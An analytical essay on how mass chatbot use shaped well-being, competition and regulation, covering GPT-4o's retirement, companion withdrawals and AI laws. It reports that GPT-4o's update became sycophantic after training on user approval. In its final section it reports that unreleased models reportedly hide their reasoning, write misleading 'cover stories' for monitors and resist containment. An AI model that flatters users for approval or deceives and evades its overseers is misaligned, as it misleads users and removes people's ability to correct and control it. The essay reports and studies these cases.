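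The researchers suggest that people ask someone else when they can't ask a chatbot. Some participants got recipes from relatives or worked through ideas with colleagues, although only 7.7% of the written answers explicitly described turning to people instead of AI. About 42% described better social lives, another 42% reported little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed experiences. The difference in time spent socialising grew over the two weeks, which is consistent with people gradually changing their habits.

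Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the time they usually spent on it each day made no difference. One explanation is that long-standing users had stopped asking other people for help. However, the researchers did not randomly assign how long anyone had used ChatGPT, so early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

### A small effect among paid volunteers

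An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is hard to notice in any one person. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had abstained for two weeks would be less lonely about 53 times out of 100. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. Zhao and colleagues chose the trial's size to detect an effect of 0.3.

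Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI. Those who completed two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for one day, and some may have felt that the effort should have done them good. The follow-up results hint at this, since people in the two-week group reported using AI less than the others did, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference between the groups.

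More people dropped out of the one-day group. At the end of the trial, 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the one-day group remained. At the follow-up, 76% and 66% remained, a total of 442 of the original 625 people. This could distort the result if the people who left the one-day group had become less lonely than those who stayed. Dropout could account for the whole effect of −0.16 only if the 110 missing people were about 0.3 standard deviations less lonely than their group's average. That gap is fairly large, so dropout more likely changed the size of the effect than created it. Estimates for the end of the trial were similar when the researchers adjusted for uneven dropout.

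The trial is better evidence about ordinary users than about the most dependent ones. Participants had to be willing to stop for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who would have refused or asked for more. Even so, about one in five of those who finished the two weeks broke the rules. Working time is also a weak test of dependence at work, since people could have worked the same hours and got less done.

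Still, the participants were daily users, and most of those who finished the study went without AI assistants for two weeks with no measurable loss of well-being. If ordinary practical use makes people slightly lonelier, counting only conversations about feelings will miss the effect.

### How users' ratings made GPT-4o more flattering

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. An update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

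In training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals. For this update, the company added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen:

R = (1 − w) × M + w × A

Here R is the total reward, M the score on the main signal, A the score for user approval, and w the weight given to approval. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. At w = 0.1, the frank reply earns the higher reward, 0.77 to 0.63. At w = 0.4, the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.68. With these scores, training favours flattery once w passes one third, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model.

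The company's checks also relied partly on approval. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as reasons to stop a launch.

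By the first Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Iterative deployment worked as OpenAI intends, since mass use revealed a fault that the tests had missed, but it also exposed the public to that fault. The fault was fairly easy to correct because users had known the new version for only a few days and the older one was ready to replace it.

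### The protests of August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. The next day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was available to all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (Willison, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman saying that attachment to AI models "feels different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people relied on.

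Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. One person had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its loss without notice "a huge blow". Many people objected to having no choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

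The posts came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. They show why some people protested, but not how many users were attached to GPT-4o or whether the protesters forced OpenAI to act. The company had little reason to refuse, since many protesters were paying customers and it could restore an old model in a few days.

After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI could still move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model mid-chat, whichever model the user had chosen. The head of ChatGPT confirmed this in September, as Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. A company can therefore keep a model available but limit its use in the conversations where it is most likely to do harm. Some staff wanted to go further, and in November one wrote on X that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". The post later disappeared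 from the site.

### GPT-4o's retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now offered the warmth and help with creative work that users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If the company meant 0.1% of its 800 to 900 million weekly users, that would be 800,000 to 900,000 people, equivalent to a little under 2% of its roughly 50 million subscribers. The number would be lower if the company meant daily users. Having to select the old model manually may also have reduced its use.

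Users protested again. Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept", according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI kept to its retirement date. Business customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers could still access some versions directly. The version closest to the one in ChatGPT was no longer available by 17 February, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o.

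Two weeks was short notice after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Model release notes* show that the company gave more notice before two later retirements, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for the o3 model.

The campaign continued after OpenAI withdrew the model. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. They discussed the quality of the replacements and OpenAI's conduct as well as personal attachment. In October 2026 some supporters were still asking for GPT-4o back, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, and compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe.

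Publishing GPT-4o's weights would let supporters keep the model without OpenAI having to run it. But OpenAI could not correct or withdraw the copies people ran themselves, or redirect risky conversations with them. This would be especially awkward with GPT-4o because families suing OpenAI blame its agreeable replies for several deaths.

### Lost companions in China and limits for teenagers

In the months before China's national rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026, several companies there restricted or removed companion characters that users had created. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 89 posts and more than 3,400 comments and replies on the social network RedNote in *When AI Companions Disappear*. Some users moved their companions to other services or rebuilt them on their own computers, but saving conversations did not always bring back the shared memories or the familiar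 manner.

These users also argued about who was to blame. Some companies had adjusted their companions and kept them running, so users could ask whether the rules had required the others to withdraw theirs. Yuan and colleagues chose the posts to understand people's experiences, so their study doesn't measure how common those experiences were. It does show one way a withdrawal can make later correction harder, since neither the company nor the regulator can reach a companion on someone's own computer.

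Character.AI closed open-ended chat to users under 18 on 25 November 2025. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of its young users, notes that anyone can sign up with a false age and some young people apparently still get in. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes teenagers who felt that age limits on companion apps had taken away something that helped them cope. They asked for time to adjust and for limits aimed at sexual content. Their accounts and the reports of false ages can't show whether the limits left teenagers better or worse off. That would require measurements from before and after the limits took effect.

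### Would attachment protect a dangerous model?

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of several generations of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The worry is strongest for sycophancy, because it is part of what people like about the model. If users protest and the company gives in, the sycophancy continues to affect people. This can happen without any model planning it or resisting shutdown.

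The events of August 2025 fit part of this account. After users protested, GPT-4o stayed available for six more months, and such delays can harm people. If 800,000 people had used the model throughout and it had seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them each week, an invented rate, it would have harmed about 200 people over the six months. People who moved to another model would also have faced some risk.

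But OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August as part of the GPT-5 launch, not as an emergency recall. It listed less emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, but it did not tell users that GPT-4o was too dangerous to keep. When it decided in April that a version of GPT-4o was faulty, it withdrew that version within days, although early testers had liked it. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o despite organised opposition. These events are therefore better evidence that attached users can delay a withdrawal than that they can prevent one.

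GPT-4o was fairly easy to retire because OpenAI had replacements and few people still chose it. A model that hospitals or software companies had built into their work could be much harder to withdraw, even if nobody was attached to it. In most of these cases, people also lost only one product while others remained available. Gradual disempowerment would require people to be unable to do without AI in general. The volunteers in the trial managed without it for two weeks, but an organisation that no longer has the staff to do the work might be unable to do the same.

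A company can also make a model's withdrawal easier for attached users. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that users who thought a change was reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion, while those who ended the relationship themselves had more sense of closure. Bringing a model back for an unspecified period could therefore prolong the distress it is meant to relieve. Setting a fixed end date and giving users time to say goodbye seems kinder, especially as Kirk and colleagues found that sadness at parting grew over a month of use. Ninety days' notice is reasonable for an outdated model, but a company that finds a dangerous fault would have to withdraw the model first and help its users afterwards.

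## What mass use did to competition, spending and rules

After ChatGPT became popular, Google sped up its ethical reviews of AI products and planned to reconsider how much risk it would take. But competition over AI had begun years earlier, and by 2026 business customers, governments and hopes for future models were driving much of it. Mass use also gave lawmakers a reason to act, and 16 American states passed laws on chatbots in the first seven months of 2026. Few of the new rules depend on how many people use a system, and some of the most dangerous models of late 2026 have no public users.

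### Google's code red

In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google saw ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search engine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022). The newspaper later saw a company presentation about a fast-track review called the "Green Lane". Google was pushing the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products more quickly. It also planned to let development teams do their own reviews and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. The forum post *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*, which quotes the Times article, calls this evidence that the race was eroding safety.

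The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) draws on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta. One said that Meta staff had written memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. Meta had released the chatbot BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT, but it impressed few people. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said BlenderBot was boring "because it was made safe". But BlenderBot had also made racist comments, so excessive caution is at best part of the reason for its poor reception.

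ChatGPT's popularity explains the rush better than any technical breakthrough. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said that ChatGPT's technology was not necessarily better than what Google and Meta already had. Google had its own chatbot model, LaMDA, but let consumers use only a limited version. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her, argued that Google had been slow because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation. ChatGPT gave Google that reason by threatening its main business.

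The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google reviewers had tried to stop the launch of Bard because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Picciano's *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* quotes the article at length. At Microsoft, ethicists and other staff had warned ten months earlier that a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things the company could fix later. Both companies said they had limited the first releases and built filters against harmful content.

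Schillace also argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that the difference is sometimes "measured in weeks". Later figures only partly support this. Mehta's (2025) ruling on Google's search monopoly, *United States v. Google LLC*, cites OpenAI's estimates that ChatGPT had about 85% of American chatbot use in December 2024 and Google's Gemini 7%, while Microsoft's Copilot and a smaller rival, Perplexity, shared most of the rest. Being first may have helped OpenAI, but Microsoft gained no lasting lead over Google by opening its chatbot to the public six weeks earlier.

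The threat to search was also smaller than it looked in 2023. That February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today" in search (Stratechery, *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*). He said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google (Fortune, 2023). Google reportedly went into a "panic" when Samsung considered making Bing the default search engine on its phones, and began work on a new AI search engine (Fortune, 2023). Nadella later put his challenge down to "exuberance" (The Decoder, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search*, 2023). Mehta found in 2025 that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines, and that Google's American searches had risen by 1.5% to 2% after it added AI summaries.

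### A race that began before ChatGPT

Microsoft was already afraid of falling behind in 2019. In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email thread about Google's lead that came out in the antitrust case, chief technology officer Kevin Scott wrote that he had become "very, very worried". Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce BERT, a Google language model, even though it had the design to copy, and Scott thought the company was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief to explain "why I want us to do this". Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy* links these worries to Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion.

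Competition was part of why OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kevin Roose reported, in a column reproduced in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023), that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November 2022, executives told staff to release a chatbot based on an older model within two weeks. Some feared that a rival would release one first, and they also hoped to collect feedback for GPT-4.

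This account suggests that without ChatGPT, the public would have seen a stronger chatbot a few months later, and Google would probably have reacted then. ChatGPT's success therefore seems to have brought the public race forward by months, and perhaps made it more intense, but it did not create the rivalry.

The data from mass use gives companies one lasting reason to hurry. Riedl thought OpenAI's real advantage was two years of feedback from people who had used its language models. Noam Shazeer of Character.AI said that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he applied users' feedback to the product. A company that gets users early can improve its chatbot faster and so attract more users. Training on users' feedback can also make a chatbot more flattering, as it did in April 2025, when OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings.

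Companies have kept competing for consumers. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own "code red" over Gemini's growth, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

### Who the spending is for

Within about two months of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI reached a $10 billion deal with Microsoft, ten times the size of the 2019 investment. By September 2025, companies were putting "hundreds of billions of dollars" into generative AI products, according to Judge Mehta, quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Both totals include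 some spending that has nothing to do with AI.

What consumers pay for chatbots is small by comparison. ChatGPT had about 50 million subscribers in early 2026. If all of them paid $20 a month, the price at which OpenAI introduced its subscription, they would bring in

50 million × $20 × 12 = $12 billion a year.

The planned spending for 2026 is about 60 times this subscription revenue. Data centres last for years, so it may be fairer to spread the cost over five, but that is still $148 billion a year, or 12 times that revenue. Other chatbots have subscribers too, and companies can earn money from free users through advertising. Still, today's subscriptions alone could not justify spending on this scale, so investors must be counting on much higher revenue from businesses, from advertising or from models that can do far more.

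Anthropic also shows that a company can compete without a mass audience. Tech Brew (2026) reported in February that ChatGPT had more mobile users than Claude, Gemini, Grok and two Chinese models combined, but that Anthropic was still competing strongly with OpenAI. Much of the recent growth in use of OpenAI's models likewise came from other companies' software.

Governments also put pressure on AI companies. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in early 2026 and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The article also points to competition between the United States and China. A company that refuses a contract on safety grounds may therefore lose it to a rival, however many people use its chatbot.

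ChatGPT's popularity was probably the main cause of the hurried launches in early 2023. It explains the 2026 spending plans much less well, although it may have helped convince investors that people would use later AI products.

### OpenAI's case for learning by release

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, OpenAI gave its reasons for releasing AI in stages. OpenAI uses AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

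1. Nobody can plan well for AGI in advance, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong.
2. People learn more from using real systems, so developers should release successively more powerful ones and correct mistakes as they appear.
3. Gradual release gives the public, governments and the economy time to adapt and to make rules while the stakes are still low.
4. It therefore reduces the number of situations in which humanity has only "one shot to get it right".

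OpenAI also expected wide access to spread power and bring in more ideas. But it acknowledged that releases could help malicious people, disrupt society and speed up an unsafe race. It wrote that it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed the fourth step. He was commenting on a draft in which OpenAI hoped to "avoid" such one-shot situations; the published version has "minimize" instead. He expected AI's abilities to change sharply at some point, whatever companies had released before, so he thought experience with weak systems would not prepare anyone for strong ones. He also argued that developers could learn from a model without releasing it, for example by studying its internal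 workings. He found OpenAI's promise to change plans too vague to understand.

The blogger Scott Alexander focused on the pace of OpenAI's releases in his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He pointed out that a company that really wanted society to adapt would wait until people had adjusted to one system before releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November and helped Microsoft with Bing in February, and GPT-4 was on its way.

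Alexander also argued that harmless chatbots can do harm by shortening the time researchers have to learn how to control superintelligence. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimate for its arrival from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave eight years instead of 20. This change is weak evidence that chatbots sped up progress, because forecasters may have learned from ChatGPT how far AI had already come. Alexander thought they had overreacted. AI has progressed very fast since then, but that does not show how much of the progress ChatGPT caused.

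### Nearly three years to a test for emotional reliance

If learning by release works well, developers should turn what they see in public use into tests fairly quickly. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. It already tested for suicide and self-harm. The announcement came almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, and more than two and a half years after Bing's declarations of love and the grief of Replika users had shown how strongly people could respond to a chatbot.

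The delay mattered more because use was growing quickly. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, doubling about every eight months. With steady doubling at that rate, about half of all use up to any date falls in the previous eight months. If OpenAI had introduced the test eight months earlier and it had led to better replies, about half of all ChatGPT use up to October 2025 would have come after the improvement.

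OpenAI learned from public use, and some rare problems would have been hard to find without a great many users. But it didn't take hundreds of millions of users to discover that people grow attached to friendly chatbots. Kirk and colleagues measured this in a month with about 2,000 people, and a company could run such a trial before a release.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model named Astra because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks. This was in line with its promise to change its plans. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if abilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September, the company announced that it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers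 ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. But the pause was short, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it reasons both to look careful and to hurry.

### An open letter, a summit and public opinion

In late March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4 came out, more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI. They warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". The signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No pause followed, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

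The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also led to the scientific reviews that Bengio and colleagues now write. Both the letter and the declaration were mainly about what future models might be able to do. ChatGPT had probably made politicians and journalists more willing to listen to such warnings, but it's hard to separate its influence from GPT-4's.

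By 2026 the American public was worried too, and wide use of chatbots had evidently not reassured them. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about two-thirds of adults thought AI was advancing too fast, about a fifth thought the pace was right, and 2% thought it was too slow. Four in ten expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, far more than expected a positive one. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most, yet they were more likely than older people to expect harm.

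The survey also found that 30% of adults said chatbots help their productivity, while 5% said they hurt it. People can like a tool and still worry about where the technology is going. "Too fast" might also refer to several things, including privacy, since about seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure. The answers are good evidence of public unease, but not of whether AI is moving too fast.

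About 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies. Lack of confidence in the government rose by 20 points among Democrats, to 74%, but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. A new president took office between the two surveys, so part of the change is probably a reaction to who governs rather than to AI.

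### Laws that count users and laws that do not

Lawmakers have decided which companies a rule applies to based on the number of users, the product's purpose, the computing power used in training and the developer's revenue.

| Law | What brings a company or product under it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU, for the strictest duties | In force |
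| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training, for the strictest duties on general-purpose models; the number of users can also count | Model rules apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | A chatbot that can meet a user's social needs | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Powerful models; the strictest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
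| New York's RAISE Act | Powerful models from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Digital Services Act is the law tied most directly to mass use. Services used by more than about a tenth of the EU's population must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. But legislators wrote the law for online platforms and search engines, so it fits a chatbot's search feature better than its private conversations. The strictest duties begin only four months after the European Commission formally designates a service.

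The AI Act mainly uses the computing power spent on training a model as a sign of what the model can do. The Commission can also consider how many people and businesses use a model when deciding whether it poses a "systemic risk". Wide use can therefore help bring a model trained with less computing power under the strictest rules, though a highly capable model can fall under them even with few users.

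Under SB 243, companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, but a general-purpose assistant can count as a companion if it can keep up a relationship over several conversations.

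That breadth is sensible. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, concludes that the distinction between "AI companions" and other chatbots people use for company is not meaningful for policy. The risks come from the underlying models and from design features such as flattery and attempts to prolong conversations.

According to JCOTS, more than 30 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed laws by the end of July. Ten of the laws have provisions for minors. The emphasis on children is partly tactical, because a White House order discouraged burdensome state AI laws but exempted child safety. JCOTS found little scientific evidence yet that particular design features cause harm across the population. It recommended legislation anyway, arguing that governments had waited too long with social media and that companies' voluntary promises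 had done little. Its proposals include making companies disclose more, which would help fill the gap in the evidence.

The RAISE Act targets catastrophic risk. It will require large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 53 already requires published plans but allows 15 days for incident reports. According to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, two members of Congress, one from each party, have proposed a similar national law, the FRONTIER Act.

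Revenue indicates which companies can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory could build a powerful model, not release it and earn nothing. A threshold based on either revenue or number of users would miss that laboratory.

Governments can also act without these laws. In the summer of 2026 the White House raised a security vulnerability in Anthropic's models. Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the government imposed export controls that took the Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Competition law now covers chatbots too. In his 2025 ruling, Mehta banned exclusive contracts for distributing the Gemini app because he did not want Google's dominance in search to carry over to AI.

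### Distraction or early warning

People who worry about AI disagree over how much attention the harms of everyday use deserve. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argues that present threats should come before "far-flung" ones, and that existing law should apply to technology companies. She describes competition between these companies as "a race to the bottom" in AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*. Someone who fears catastrophe could reply that legislatures have limited time, and that break reminders for teenagers will not stop a dangerous model.

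California regulated both the most powerful models and companion chatbots within two weeks in autumn 2025, when its governor signed SB 53 and then SB 243. This is some evidence that attention to chatbots doesn't make a state less likely to regulate the most powerful models, but it comes from only one state, and far more states have passed chatbot laws than laws on the most powerful models. Without the lawsuits and the worried parents, though, many of those states might have passed no AI law at all.

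Everyday harms could also act as a warning. Scott Alexander calls this the "fire alarm" argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A frightening but limited accident might persuade governments and companies to cooperate before AI becomes truly dangerous, so it would be better for the accident to happen early. Alexander doubted that people would respond well, since most had laughed when Bing's chatbot threatened users.

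The flattering version of GPT-4o is a better example of a useful warning. Researchers worry that stronger models will likewise learn to earn rewards in unintended ways, such as cheating. A consumer product demonstrated this deeper problem publicly and with fairly little harm, but it did not show how to solve the problem in a model that can hide what it is doing.

Consumers may get no warning of other dangers. A model's skill at breaking into computer networks does not show in ordinary conversations, and a person planning an attack will not report the model for helping. Developers have to test specifically for such abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra.

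### Dangerous models without public users

Some of the most serious concerns in late 2026 are about models the public has never used. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some models reportedly conceal their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some staff think the problems can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

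The people Mills quotes are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But the companies' replies offered little reassurance. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back. Mills also reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hacking of the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

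A company can also rely heavily on a model it never intends to sell. In August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release it. The formula for expected harm to users would put the risk of such a model at zero because consumers cannot receive a harmful reply from it, but it could still write faulty code for later systems, attack a computer network or escape its developers' control.

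Mass use can still affect these models indirectly. Subscriptions help pay for training, user feedback improves later versions, and companies that compete for customers have less time for safety work. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. A company that sold only to businesses and governments could face the same temptation.

If companies keep their strongest models to themselves, OpenAI's 2023 argument for gradual release becomes harder to apply. Fewer people could misuse the models, but the public and governments would lose the chance to learn from them, and the next release might be the sudden change OpenAI wanted to avoid. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report risks from internal use, which would give outsiders some of the information they now get from using released models.
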